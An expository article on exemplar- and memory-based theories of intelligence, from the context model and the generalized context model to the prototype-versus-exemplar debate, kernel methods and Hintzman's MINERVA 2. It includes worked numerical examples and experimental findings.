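# Memory-Based Accounts of Intelligence

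## What a memory-based account of intelligence claims

According to memory-based accounts of intelligence, much of what looks like reasoning is recall. A mind or machine stores past cases, finds those that resemble a new problem, and uses their outcomes to build an answer. Psychologists have used this idea to explain how people sort objects into categories, judge quantities and learn to speak, and computer scientists have written working programs based on it. The rival view is that intelligent behaviour depends on general knowledge, such as rules, which a person or program applies step by step.

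People can use either route to make the same everyday judgement. *Exemplar-based inference in multi-attribute decision making* (Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson, 2008) describes a teacher who has to predict her students' final grades from four test results. For Robin, she combines what each test indicates into a prediction. A high score on the winter exam points to a high grade, and so does a middling score on the national exam, because that exam is very hard. She then notices that Lisa's scores look much like Robin's, remembers that she gave Robin 8 out of 10, and gives Lisa an 8 as well.

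### Four steps and a formula

What the teacher did for Lisa follows a scheme that nearly all memory-based theories share. The system stores cases, each with its outcome. It meets a new item, which psychologists call the probe or cue. It gives every stored case a weight according to how closely that case resembles the probe. Then it combines the stored outcomes, and cases with large weights count for more:

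$$\text{answer}(q) = \frac{\sum_i w(q, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i w(q, x_i)}$$

Here $q$ is the probe, $x_i$ is a stored case, $y_i$ is its outcome, and $w(q, x_i)$ is the weight given to that case. Suppose the teacher also remembers Tom, whose scores were quite unlike Lisa's and who ended with a 5. If Robin gets a weight of 0.9 and Tom a weight of 0.1, the formula gives 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5, or 7.7. This is soft retrieval, in which many stored cases contribute to the answer. Hard retrieval returns only one exact or best match, so the prediction for Lisa is Robin's 8. Because the formula takes an average, its answer can't fall outside the range of the stored outcomes.

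The formula predicts almost nothing until someone specifies the weights. Two students may have similar exam scores but very different attendance, so how similar they are depends on which features count. Psychologists call the uneven weighting of features selective attention. Hahn and Chater (1998) point out in *Similarity and rules* that a similarity theory's predictions depend almost entirely on what the similarities are, just as a rule theory's predictions depend almost entirely on the rules.

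An exemplar, or instance, is a stored record of one case, and a trace is the record that one experience leaves in memory. A prototype is a stored summary of a category's typical member. A person who recognises dogs by prototype compares a new animal with one averaged dog, not with each dog she has met. A rule is a procedure that applies in the same way to every case it covers, including unfamiliar ones. An explicit inference algorithm is a fixed sequence of steps that derives an answer. Samuel Hannah's *Feature Representations and Analytic/Nonanalytic Processing* (2005) takes addition as the model case because it applies an explicit set of operations to highly abstract symbols. Column addition works just as well on two numbers that nobody has added before.

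The German biologist Richard Semon set out much of the scheme in books of 1904 and 1909. According to *Richard Semon's Theory of Memory* (Schacter, Eich and Tulving, 1978), he held that each event leaves its own trace, which he named an "engram", and that the return of part of the original situation can revive the whole. He held that a kind of resonance merges what several sources contribute. He also thought that new experiences call up old ones on their way into memory, so a trace is never a plain copy of the event. Psychologists of the time had little interest in retrieval and almost completely ignored him. In 1978 the psychologist Lee Brooks argued, without Semon's vocabulary, that people can categorise a thing by recalling the most similar things they have met, without analysing its structure. The context model, one of the most influential exemplar models of categories, appeared the same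 year. In artificial intelligence, Craig Stanfill and David Waltz used the name memory-based reasoning in the 1980s for programs that worked directly from stored examples, while researchers in case-based reasoning built systems that adapt the recorded solution of an old problem to a new one.

### How much retrieval is supposed to explain

The boldest claim is that a mind stores only instances and computes every abstraction at the moment of recall. Ambridge (2019) made this case for language in *Against stored abstractions*. He argued that when a child produces a form she has never heard, she draws an analogy on the spot across many remembered examples, weighting each by its similarity to the target, so she needs no stored grammatical rule.

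Two objections to this position are much older than Ambridge's article. In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) objected that a store of every experience seems to need unlimited space and some way of searching it. They also asked what counts as an instance. A sentence is a sequence of words and a word is a sequence of letters, so a theorist who treats "hearing a word" as a raw experience has already assumed some abstraction. To avoid abstraction, the mind would have to store every event in full detail.

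Their own model reflects the more moderate claim that the system stores learned structure but still relies mostly on retrieval. The model is a network of simple units that excite or inhibit one another through connections, each with a strength, or weight. These weights are different from the similarity weights in the formula above. After each experience the model adjusts its connections slightly, and this adjustment is the trace, which lets a fragment of the same pattern later bring back the rest. All the traces are combined in a single set of connections, so whatever many experiences have in common is strengthened. The network then behaves as though it had learned a prototype or a rule, though it can still preserve some peculiarities of particular events. The model merges experiences when it stores them, whereas in Ambridge's account the merging happens at recall.

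Language models also keep what they learn in weights. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Training automatically adjusts the network's weights, often many billions of numbers, to improve its predictions over enormous amounts of text. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed. The context is the text the model receives when it is used, which may include a question, instructions, a document or a few worked examples. Such a model might therefore retrieve something from either its weights or its context.

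Ambridge gave up the boldest claim within a year. In his reply to critics, *Abstractions made of exemplars* (2020), he agreed that the choice between exemplars and abstractions was something of a false dichotomy. He now proposed that people store the examples they hear, subject to attention and forgetting, and also re-represent them at several levels of abstraction, much as neural language models such as GPT-3 do.

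Karlsson and her colleagues make the most modest kind of claim, that retrieval is one system among several. In their experiments, people learn to judge how poisonous fictitious bugs are from four features, such as leg length. In one version of the task, toxicity starts at 50 and the features add 4, 3, 2 and 1. A learner can discover these amounts by comparing bugs two at a time. For example, if a bug with all four features scores 60 and a bug that lacks only the first scores 56, the first feature is worth 4. In other versions, the features do not simply add up, and such comparisons give inconsistent answers. The theory predicts that people will then rely on remembered bugs instead. Karlsson and her colleagues found this shift in some tasks and a persistent failure to shift in others, which they took as a sign that people choose a strategy deliberately rather than automatically.

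Hahn and Chater also reached a mixed view, but from the record of artificial intelligence up to the 1990s. Programs built on rules had worked only in narrow specialisms, because common-sense rules nearly always have exceptions. Programs built on similarity needed vast numbers of cases and performed badly when those cases had irrelevant features. A program that stores cases can add each new experience, but it cannot absorb a general statement such as "every mushroom in this wood is poisonous", which a rule-based program can add directly. People learn in both ways, and Western legal systems similarly use both precedent and statute.

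### Why rules and retrieval are hard to tell apart

A large enough store of cases can give the same answers as a rule. For example, a table of the sums of all 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 gives exactly the answers that column addition gives. For categories, the table need not be complete, provided that most probes have a neighbour, a stored case close to them, with the right label. Hahn and Chater cite Thomas Cover and Peter Hart's 1967 proof that, under mild assumptions, a method that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour makes less than twice as many errors as the best possible method as the number of stored cases grows without limit. This guarantee holds only in the limit, and the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant features.

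A more abstract worry is that rules and similarity are not really distinct. Any recipe for computing similarity is itself a rule. Conversely, one can turn any rule into a similarity measure by counting two items as alike only when the rule gives them the same output. Hahn and Chater give a less contrived example, a category of imaginary animals called builders. The rule "at least two of long legs, angular body and spots" picks out the same animals as comparison with a prototype that has all three, and so does a very simple neural network.

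They resolve this by asking whether a new item must match a stored item completely or can match it partially, and whether the stored item is more abstract than the new one or equally detailed.

| | Stored item more abstract than the probe | Stored item as detailed as the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Match is all or nothing | Rule: if it barks and is furry, it is a dog | Memory bank: recognises exact repeats only |
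| Match comes in degrees | Some prototype theories: most of a list of typical features must be present | Similarity to past cases: it looks most like an animal that was a dog |

The contrived similarity measure now fails, because real similarity depends on shared properties and comes in degrees. The format of the knowledge does not matter either. "Monkeys like bananas" works as a rule when someone applies it to a particular monkey, and as a stored case when someone uses it to guess that gorillas like bananas too.

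This analysis creates a difficulty for the moderate claim. Hahn and Chater leave standard neural networks out of the table because these networks keep no past inputs to match against new ones and only pass activation through their weights. Similar inputs do tend to produce similar outputs, but this can happen without the network comparing them. McClelland and Rumelhart, however, describe their network as retrieving. Whether a network's use of its weights counts as retrieval is partly a matter of definition, and that affects how to interpret the experimental evidence on networks.

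### Signs that separate them

Hahn and Chater reviewed the tests psychologists use and concluded that no single test is decisive, though several that agree can be persuasive. A test can usually refute one account more easily than it can establish the other, because a third kind of mechanism may be at work.

One way to test whether an answer came from retrieval is to keep the probe fixed and change the stored cases near it. If the answer was retrieved, it should shift when nearby cases are removed or added. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) applies this test to machines. Suppose colour decides the name of an object, so that green things are "daxes" and purple things are "feps". After seeing a green diamond and a purple diamond, a learner has to name a green circle. A learner that uses the colour rule and one that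 goes by overall similarity should both answer "dax". If a purple circle is added to the training set, nothing changes for the rule learner. The similarity learner no longer has a clear answer, since the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. The drop in accuracy between the two conditions measures reliance on exemplars. On a simple two-dimensional problem, a linear model showed no drop, a purely similarity-based model showed a large one, and neural networks fell in between, with larger networks dropping more. Across their experiments, which included text and images, Dasgupta and colleagues classed the standard networks of the time as exemplar-based.

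The effect of neighbours can be fragile in people. Brooks and his colleagues reported that remembered examples sway people's classifications even when they have a rule to follow. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* (2023) did not reproduce this effect after controlling for confounds. The effect came back when the new items looked more like the training items, which suggests that a close perceptual match is necessary.

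How often a case has occurred should also matter, because a case stored ten times enters the formula's sum ten times and shifts the answers for similar cases towards its own outcome. A rule contains no record of which items a person has met, so someone following a rule should do equally well on familiar and new items. Some psychologists have used this equality as a working definition of rule use. But a person might follow a rule and still recognise old items through a separate memory, so doing better on familiar items would not prove that they were not using a rule.

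Rule-based and memory-based accounts differ in how they treat exceptions. A person who uses a rule must store its exceptions separately, and a stored exception affects no other case. In a memory-based system, an exception is stored with the other cases and can cause errors on anything that resembles it. Experimenters have tested this difference with items that satisfy the rule for one category but look like members of another, and have sometimes found that both the rule and the resemblance influence people's answers. Hahn and Chater suggested a related test that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried. A person who misremembers a rule should make errors on whole classes of items, whereas a person who misremembers one instance should make errors only on that instance and similar ones.

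The clearest test of a memory-based account uses probes that lie far from anything stored. In the bug task, learners see 11 of the 16 possible bugs, and the two extremes, with toxicities of 50 and 60, are among the five held back. Someone who has worked out what each feature adds will give 60 for the bug with all four. The averaging formula cannot go above 59, the highest value in the store, and if each differing feature cuts a case's weight to a tenth, it gives 57.3 for this bug. In other experiments on a comparable problem, people learn to press a button for longer as a stimulus gets larger. When shown a stimulus larger than any in training, they can press for longer than they have before. Hahn and Chater count this as strong evidence against pure similarity, but not as proof of a rule, because a network with one input, one output and no stored rule could easily learn to do the same.

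## Classifying new items by their similarity to remembered ones

*Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) gave the averaging formula a precise measure of similarity and used it to explain how people sort things into categories. Many psychologists at the time favoured prototypes, and they had good evidence. After people learn to sort patterns into categories, they classify each category's prototype, which they have never seen, about as fast and as accurately as the patterns they trained on. It looked as though they had stored an average of the patterns. Medin and Schaffer proposed that stored exemplars could produce the same behaviour without a stored average.

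### The context model

Take objects with four features, each with two possible values: red or green, triangle or circle, large or small, one shape or two. Writing 1 for one value and 0 for the other turns every object into a four-digit code, so that 1110 and 1010 differ only in the second feature. To find the similarity of two objects, start with 1 and multiply by a number between 0 and 1 for each feature on which they differ. The number is small when the difference is conspicuous and close to 1 when people hardly notice it. The probability that a person puts probe $q$ in category A is the share of the total similarity that comes from stored A items:

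$$P(A \mid q) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} s(q,i)}{\sum_{i \in A} s(q,i) + \sum_{i \in B} s(q,i)}$$

This is the same weighted average the teacher used for Lisa's grade, with an outcome of 1 for every stored A and 0 for every stored B.

Because feature similarities are multiplied, a single mismatch can make the overall similarity very small. A mannequin matches a human being on many features, yet nobody takes it for one, because it isn't alive. Multiplying also favours one close match over several moderate ones. Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. A new item that differs from one stored item in one feature and from another in three has a total similarity of 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208. If it differed from both in two features, the total would be only 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, although the average number of mismatches is the same.

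Taken literally, the formula implies that a person compares the probe with everything in memory. Medin and Schaffer pointed out that the probe might instead remind the person of just one stored item. If the chance of recalling each item is proportional to its similarity to the probe, choices over many trials follow the same formula.

They also used the mismatch numbers to represent attention and forgetting. Someone who suspects that colour determines the category may store little about form, so a difference in form hardly lowers similarity. Forgetting makes items less distinct, so every mismatch number moves towards 1.

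### Five A items against four B items

Their best-known test uses nine training items. Category A contains 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contains 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The prototype of A, which has the most common value of each feature, is 1111. Item 1110 differs from it in one feature and 1010 in two, so 1110 is the better example of A under a prototype theory.

The context model predicts the opposite order. If the mismatch number is 0.2 for every feature, the probe 1110 has a similarity of 1 to its stored copy, 0.2 to 1010, and 0.04 to each of the other three A items, for a total of 1.32. Its similarities to the B items are 0.2 for 1100, 0.2 for 0110, 0.0016 for 0001 and 0.008 for 0000, for a total of about 0.41. The probability of an A response is 1.32 / 1.73, or 0.76. For 1010, the A items contribute 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.008 + 0.008 = 1.416 and the B items only 0.128,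 so the probability is 0.92.

The difference comes from the items' neighbours. Item 1010 is one feature away from two other A items and at least two features away from every B item. Item 1110 is one feature away from only one other A item and from two B items, which makes it easier to mistake for a B. A theory that adds up evidence feature by feature can't account for this. The two items differ only in the second feature, where 1110 has the value more typical of A, so such a theory predicts that 1110 is at least as easy to classify, whatever weights it gives the features.

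Thirty-two paid volunteers learned the nine items as cards showing geometric shapes. They saw one card at a time, guessed A or B, and heard whether they were right. Training ended after one errorless run through the cards or after 16 runs, and only 19 people completed an errorless run. After a few minutes on an unrelated task, everyone classified all 16 possible cards without feedback. Another 32 people learned the same design with schematic faces, which differed in eye height, eye separation, nose length and mouth height. Only 14 of them mastered it, even with up to 32 runs.

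The table sets the model's figures beside the average number of errors that people made on each item while learning.

| Item | Category | Features shared with 1111 | Probability of a correct answer, mismatch = 0.2 | Errors, shapes | Errors, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | A | 3 | 0.76 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 1010 | A | 2 | 0.92 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 1011 | A | 3 | 0.95 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 1101 | A | 3 | 0.82 | 4.8 | 11.9 |
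| 0111 | A | 3 | 0.82 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 1100 | B | 2 | 0.70 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| 0110 | B | 2 | 0.70 | 5.2 | 12.9 |
| 0001 | B | 1 | 0.90 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 0000 | B | 0 | 0.95 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

A single convenient value of the mismatch number ranks the nine shapes in almost exactly the order of difficulty that people showed. Medin and Schaffer estimated a separate number for each feature, between 0.14 and 0.18, and got a rank correlation of 0.99 with the errors, compared with 0.81 for the best additive model. A single value fit the faces less well, presumably because some facial features were easier to notice than others. With a separate number for each feature, the correlation for the faces was 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the additive model.

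The evidence on the crucial pair, 1010 and 1110, is uneven. With shapes, people made reliably fewer errors on 1010 during learning. In the final test they called 1010 an A 88% of the time and 1110 an A 78% of the time, but the difference in their confidence ratings was not statistically significant. With faces, they called both items an A 97% of the time, and the difference in learning errors was reliable only among the 14 people who mastered the task. In a later speeded round, all 14 responded faster to 1010. Across all items in the final test, the context model did only slightly better than the additive one.

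The model also explains why an unseen prototype can seem familiar. Item 1111 was not in the training set, but four A items are one feature away from it and every B item is at least two away. The model puts it in A with a probability of 0.90, well above the probability for the trained item 1110. People called 1111 an A 94% of the time after learning the shapes and 98% of the time after learning the faces. So good performance on a prototype doesn't show that people have stored one.

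Prototype theorists had also relied on the finding that, over several days, accuracy drops more for trained patterns than for new ones. The context model can account for this without a separate, longer-lasting prototype. If the mismatch number rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.85 to 0.68 for the trained item 1110, and from 0.95 to 0.81 for the unseen 1111. The trained item loses more because it depended partly on its own trace. In an experiment with six training cards, Medin and Schaffer found the expected pattern after a week. Ratings of the trained cards fell from 5.3 to 4.4 on a six-point scale, while ratings of new cards fell from 3.9 to 3.8. However, several of the new cards were near the chance level of 3.5 and had little room to fall.

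### The generalized context model

The context model treats a feature as simply matching or not, but size, brightness and most other real features vary by degrees. In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the model to handle them. In his generalized context model every exemplar is a point in a psychological space, and the distance between probe $q$ and exemplar $i$ is

$$d(q,i) = \left(\sum_m w_m \, |q_m - x_{im}|^r\right)^{1/r}$$

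Here $q_m$ and $x_{im}$ are the positions of the two items on dimension $m$. The attention weights $w_m$ add up to 1, so giving more attention to one dimension takes it from the others. The exponent $r$ is 1 for dimensions that people can easily attend to separately, such as size and form, and 2 for dimensions that they tend to perceive together, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance, and the choice rule adds it up:

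$$s(q,i) = e^{-c\,d(q,i)}, \qquad P(A \mid q) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} N_i\, s(q,i)}{\sum_{\text{all } i} N_i\, s(q,i)}$$

The sensitivity $c$ controls how quickly similarity decreases, and $N_i$ is how often exemplar $i$ appeared in training. The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found it in many data sets on how people and animals extend a learned response to new stimuli.

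With two-valued features and $r = 1$, these equations reduce to the context model, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If the four attention weights are each 0.25 and the sensitivity is 6.44, each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, as in the worked example.

The second feature is nearly useless in the nine-item design, since three of the five A items and two of the four B items have a 1 there. If a learner selectively attends to the other three features, weighting them equally, average accuracy over the nine items rises from 0.84 to 0.86. Items 1110 and 1010 then become indistinguishable, each with a probability of 0.90. The advantage of 1010 over 1110 therefore depends on people continuing to attend to a feature that hardly helps them.

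People can also use remembered examples to judge whether they have seen something before. In 1977 Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth taught people to assign descriptions of imaginary individuals to two clubs. Afterwards people were most certain about the club membership of the prototypes, which they had never seen, but most confident of having seen certain frequently shown examples. Other researchers took this as evidence that people store both examples and abstractions. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky showed that stored examples alone can explain both results if recognition depends on an item's total similarity to all of them and classification depends on each category's share of that total. A frequently shown example had a total similarity of 14.9 and a prototype only 5.5, but the prototype's own club accounted for 87%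 of its total, compared with 78% for the example. With one adjustable parameter, the model's predictions had rank correlations of about 0.95 with both sets of ratings. It failed most clearly by greatly underestimating how strongly people thought they recognised an item made up entirely of features that ruled out both clubs.

### The case for prototypes

By the 1990s exemplar models dominated research on categories. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, argued that the experiments had given these models an advantage. Most used about four items per category, repeated many times, with categories that were hard to tell apart, so people may have memorised which label went with which item. Researchers also tended to fit their models to data from the end of training, when memories of individual items were strongest, and to average the data over people, which can hide individuals who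 use a prototype.

Smith and Minda therefore made larger categories of seven six-letter nonsense words, such as *gafuzi* and *wysero*. Items shared 1.8 times as many letters with members of their own category as with members of the other, compared with about 1.3 times in typical earlier studies. They fitted both models to each student's answers in successive blocks of 56 trials. In the first three blocks the prototype model fitted better, with an average squared error of 0.49 against 0.54 for categories that contained an exception, and 0.46 against 0.54 for categories without one. Late in training the two models fitted about equally well. When a second experiment extended training from 392 trials to 560, the exemplar model fitted clearly better at the end, with an error of 0.30 against 0.65 for the categories with exceptions. Each exception shared five of its six letters with the opposite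 prototype, so the prototype model could not classify it correctly. With small, poorly separated categories the exemplar model fitted better even early in training. Smith and Minda concluded that learners often start with prototypes and come to rely on exemplars as they practise.

Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that this comparison confused what people store with how consistently they respond. The basic exemplar model has people choose in proportion to the evidence, so evidence of three to one for A produces an A response only 75% of the time. Someone who nearly always picks the better-supported category will look unlike the model even if she uses nothing but exemplars. The remedy is one more number, $\gamma$:

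$$P(A \mid q) = \frac{S_A^{\gamma}}{S_A^{\gamma} + S_B^{\gamma}}$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the summed similarities to the two categories. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 lifts item 1110 from 0.76 to 0.91 with no change in memory. Nosofsky and Zaki found that an exemplar model with this addition accounted for the results of Smith and his colleagues, and that it beat the prototype models once the tests included new items.

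The reply greatly weakens the argument from the early prototype advantage, but it adds a parameter and makes the dispute harder to settle. When categories are large and well separated, the items nearest the prototype also have the most close neighbours, so the two models make nearly the same predictions and small changes to the response rule can decide which one fits better. The designs that distinguish the models, such as the nine-item one, are small and confusing enough to encourage memorising.

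Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova (2024), in *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, tried to encourage memorising without making the categories hard. In one experiment, 71 students learned which background scene belonged to each of eight cartoon animals. The scenes were all different, but each was either a forest or a mountain, and animals with the same kind of scene resembled one prototype. The students did not know this. In a surprise test, they guessed the habitats of new animals about as accurately as people who had learned the categories with feedback. The prototype model fitted most people in both groups best, though somewhat more people relied on exemplars after memorising the pairs. This is good evidence that having to memorise individual items doesn't force people to classify by exemplars. However, the categories were of a kind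 that already favoured prototypes in ordinary training, so the experiment can't show how common prototype use is with other kinds of category.

### Looking for the two kinds of memory in the brain

Brain activity might separate the prototype and exemplar models if behaviour can't do so cleanly. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020) scanned people as they learned two species of cartoon animal that differed on eight features. They calculated how closely each test animal matched the prototypes and, separately, the remembered exemplars, then looked for brain regions whose activity followed each measure.

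During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus followed the prototype match, while activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex followed the exemplar match. In the final test only the prototype signals remained. During learning, people scored 83% on trained animals and 77% on new ones equally far from the prototype. A pure prototype model cannot produce this advantage, which was no longer reliable by the final test. Bowman and colleagues concluded that both kinds of representation can exist together. The evidence that the first two regions represent only prototypes is weaker, since during learning their prototype signal was not reliably stronger than their exemplar signal.

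In *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* (Blank and Bayer, 2022), 62 volunteers decided whether dot patterns belonged to a single category, a kind of task that people with amnesia often perform fairly well. The prototype model fitted 12 people better, the exemplar model fitted 20 better, and neither model clearly fitted the remaining 30 better. Prototype signals appeared mainly in visual and parietal areas, and exemplar signals in visual areas and the hippocampus. The analysis found evidence against prototype signals in the hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the two regions where Bowman and colleagues had found them. Some people showed both kinds of signal at once.

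Both studies suggest that one person can remember both a summary of a category and individual cases from it. Their findings differ on where in the brain these memories are held, perhaps because the tasks draw on different memory systems. The exemplar signal is also hard to interpret, because the measure that Bowman and colleagues used ignores which category each remembered animal belonged to. That makes it close to the total similarity that Nosofsky used for recognition, so a brain region whose activity tracks this measure may be responding to how familiar an animal looks.

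### Rocks

Experiments with artificial animals and nonsense words don't show whether exemplar models work on categories that weren't designed for an experiment. In *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel (2017) taught beginners to sort photographs of rocks into geologists' categories. They varied which examples people studied, then tested those people on familiar and new photographs.

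Rocks don't come with a short list of features chosen by the experimenter, so the model needs a space in which to measure distance. Multidimensional scaling provides one by placing objects that people find similar close together. With a space of many dimensions and only a few adjustable numbers, the exemplar model accounted well for overall accuracy in each rock category, which categories people confused, and how performance on different kinds of item changed with the examples they had studied. This is a harder test than fitting nine cards, because the same few numbers must account for many different items and errors. The model takes the space and its features as given, though, and part of what a geology student learns may be which features to see.

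### Exemplar models as kernel methods

The generalized context model turns out to be a close relative of a family of machine-learning programs called kernel methods. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two items. A kernel method stores training cases and scores a probe by a weighted sum of its similarities to them:

$$f(q) = \sum_i a_i \, k(q, x_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the weight on stored case $i$. Exponential similarity with $r = 1$ is a standard kernel, known as the Laplacian. For two categories, the generalized context model's choice rule is the same as

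$$P(A \mid q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ln S_A - \ln S_B)}}$$

which is the logistic function, a standard way to turn a score into a probability, applied to the difference between the logarithms of the two summed similarities. ALCOVE, a network version of the model that the psychologist John Kruschke published in 1992, learns a weight for each exemplar and applies the logistic function to the difference between the weighted sums themselves. Statisticians call this kernel logistic regression.

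Taking logarithms changes a model's predictions for items far from anything stored. Suppose the only memories are an A at position 0 and a B at position 1 on one dimension, with a sensitivity of 2. For a probe at –10, the similarities are $e^{-20}$ and $e^{-22}$. Both are tiny, but the first is still about 7.4 times the second, so the generalized context model gives A a probability of 0.88, and would do the same at –100. ALCOVE, with equal weights, takes the difference between the two similarities, which is almost zero, and gives A a probability of 0.5. So a memory-based system can extend a category well beyond its stored cases, even though the averaging formula can't produce a quantity outside the range of its stored outcomes.

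The kernel view also answers the old complaint that a mind which only stores examples has learned nothing general. Kernel methods store examples, and they have performed very well on new cases in practical tasks such as reading handwritten digits. They do so only if sensitivity is neither too high nor too low. If it is too high, each probe copies the label of its nearest stored case, even when that label is an accident. The system then overfits, reproducing its training cases perfectly but doing badly on new ones. If sensitivity is too low, distant and irrelevant cases have too much influence.

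Learned exemplar weights make overfitting even easier. Suppose two stored items have a similarity of 0.99 to each other and opposite labels, +1 and –1. Weights of +100 and –100 reproduce both labels, since 100 – 99 = 1 and 99 – 100 = –1. With the usual kernels and enough freedom in the weights, a system can fit any labelling of its training items this way, including a random one, so similarity no longer constrains the answer. Machine-learning researchers prevent this by regularization, which penalises large weights so that the system learns a smoother rule, even if that rule gets a few training items wrong. They usually choose the sensitivity and the penalty by testing on cases held back from training. A prototype model is less prone to overfitting because it assumes that a category has a single centre. This assumption helps a learner with few examples if it is true, but if it is false it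 causes errors that more examples cannot correct.

Whether people regularize is an open question. ALCOVE does something similar when it learns slowly and is trained on each item only once, because no single item can then acquire a large weight, and each new item tests what it has learned so far. This protection against overfitting disappears when the same few cards are repeated, as in the nine-item experiments. Overfitting also does little harm there, because most of the test items are cards that people have already learned.

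## MINERVA 2, a model that forms general knowledge at recall

The context model and its relatives give the probability that an item belongs to a category. People who have learned a category can also describe a typical member, even one they have never encountered. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, showed that a memory containing only single experiences can produce such a description. His computer simulation, MINERVA 2, stores a separate trace of every event and no summaries. When given a category's name, it returns something close to the category's prototype.

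### The dot-pattern puzzle

In 1968 the psychologists Michael Posner and Steven Keele published experiments in which people learned to classify patterns of dots. An experimenter creates each category by placing nine dots at random to form a prototype. Moving the dots a little gives a low-level distortion, and moving them further gives a high-level distortion. In a typical later version, people learn to sort 18 distortions into categories of three, six and nine patterns. They never see the prototypes and are not told that prototypes exist.

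Right after training, people usually classify the patterns they studied better than the prototypes. Days or weeks later, they classify the prototypes just as well or better. Prototype theorists took this uneven forgetting as a sign that people store a summary of the category.

Hintzman listed several other reliable results. People classify studied patterns better than new ones, even after a delay. Among new patterns, they do best on prototypes, next best on low-level distortions and worst on high-level ones, which psychologists call a typicality effect. They also do better on new members of larger categories, but they mistakenly put more random patterns into those categories. That error is a problem for the stored-summary theory, because a more accurate summary should make random patterns easier to reject.

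### From probe to echo

MINERVA 2 represents an experience as a list of features, each with the value +1 if a property is present, –1 if it is absent, or 0 if nothing is known about it. The model copies each feature into a new trace with probability $L$, and leaves a 0 where the copying fails. Later, forgetting turns some of the remaining values into 0. A repeated event creates a separate trace each time it happens.

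At recall, the model compares the probe with every trace at once. The similarity of trace $i$ to the probe is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_j P_j\,T_{ij}$$

where $P_j$ is feature $j$ of the probe, $T_{ij}$ is the same feature of the trace, and $N_i$ counts the features on which at least one of them is not 0. Similarity runs from –1 for opposites to +1 for a perfect match. The model then cubes it to get the trace's activation, $A_i = S_i^3$, and adds up the traces to form an "echo", which has an intensity and a content:

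$$I = \sum_i A_i, \qquad C_j = \sum_i A_i\,T_{ij}$$

The intensity $I$ measures how familiar the probe seems, and Hintzman used it to model recognition and judgements of how often something has occurred. The content $C$ is a new list of features, to which each trace contributes in proportion to its activation.

Suppose memory holds three traces and the first feature stands for the category's name:

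| | Name | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | –1 |
| Trace 2 | +1 | +1 | –1 | +1 |
| Trace 3 | +1 | –1 | +1 | +1 |

The probe (+1, 0, 0, 0) contains only the name. It matches each trace on one of four features, so every similarity is 1/4 and every activation is 1/64. The echo's name feature is 3/64. On each other feature, two traces have +1 and one has –1, so the echo's value is 1/64. The echo is therefore positive on all four features, like the prototype (+1, +1, +1, +1), which is not in the store.

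The same three traces can also return a particular case. The probe (0, +1, +1, –1) is the first trace without its name. Its similarity is 3/4 to trace 1 and –1/4 to each of the others, so the activations are 27/64, –1/64 and –1/64. The echo is (25/64, 27/64, 27/64, –29/64), which supplies the missing name and keeps the negative last feature that only trace 1 has. A detailed probe therefore returns one case, while a vague probe activates many traces about equally and returns what they have in common.

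### Why the activation is a cube

Hintzman's example compares a target trace with a similarity of 0.8 to an irrelevant one with a similarity of 0.2. Without cubing, four irrelevant traces would contribute as much as the target. Cubing makes the activations 0.512 and 0.008, so it would take 64. Cubing also keeps negative similarities negative, so the contributions of unrelated traces tend to cancel.

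The cube also lets the model learn regularities that depend on combinations. For example, the model might store the letter triplets ACE, ADF, BDE and BCF. A and C each occur once with E and once with F, so neither letter alone predicts the third. When the model is given A and C, ACE shares two letters with the probe, ADF and BCF share one each, and BDE shares none. If activation were proportional to the number of shared letters, E and F would tie, with 2 for E and 1 + 1 for F. After cubing, E gets 8 and F gets 2.

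MINERVA 2 merges experiences at recall, whereas McClelland and Rumelhart's network merges them at storage. This difference matters because MINERVA 2 sets each trace's activation to the cube of its similarity to the probe. If activation were proportional to similarity and the traces were complete, the model could discard the traces and produce the same echoes from one running total for each pair of features, or 529 totals for a list of 23 features. With the cube, it would need a total for every combination of three probe features with one echo feature, or 279,841 totals. Storing separate traces avoids having to decide in advance which combinations to count. Hintzman suggested that people might even adjust the exponent to the task, lowering it to generalise broadly and raising it to make fine distinctions.

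### What the simulations reproduce

In most of Hintzman's simulations, an item had ten features for its category name and 13 for its pattern. He made high-level distortions by reversing four of a prototype's 13 pattern features, and low-level ones by reversing two. He stored three high-level distortions of one prototype, six of another and nine of a third, then probed the model with each category name. In one typical run, the echo for the nine-item category differed in sign from the prototype on only one feature, although every stored pattern differed from the prototype on four. Over 20 runs, the average correlation between echo and prototype was 0.62 for the smallest category, 0.73 for the middle one and 0.79 for the largest.

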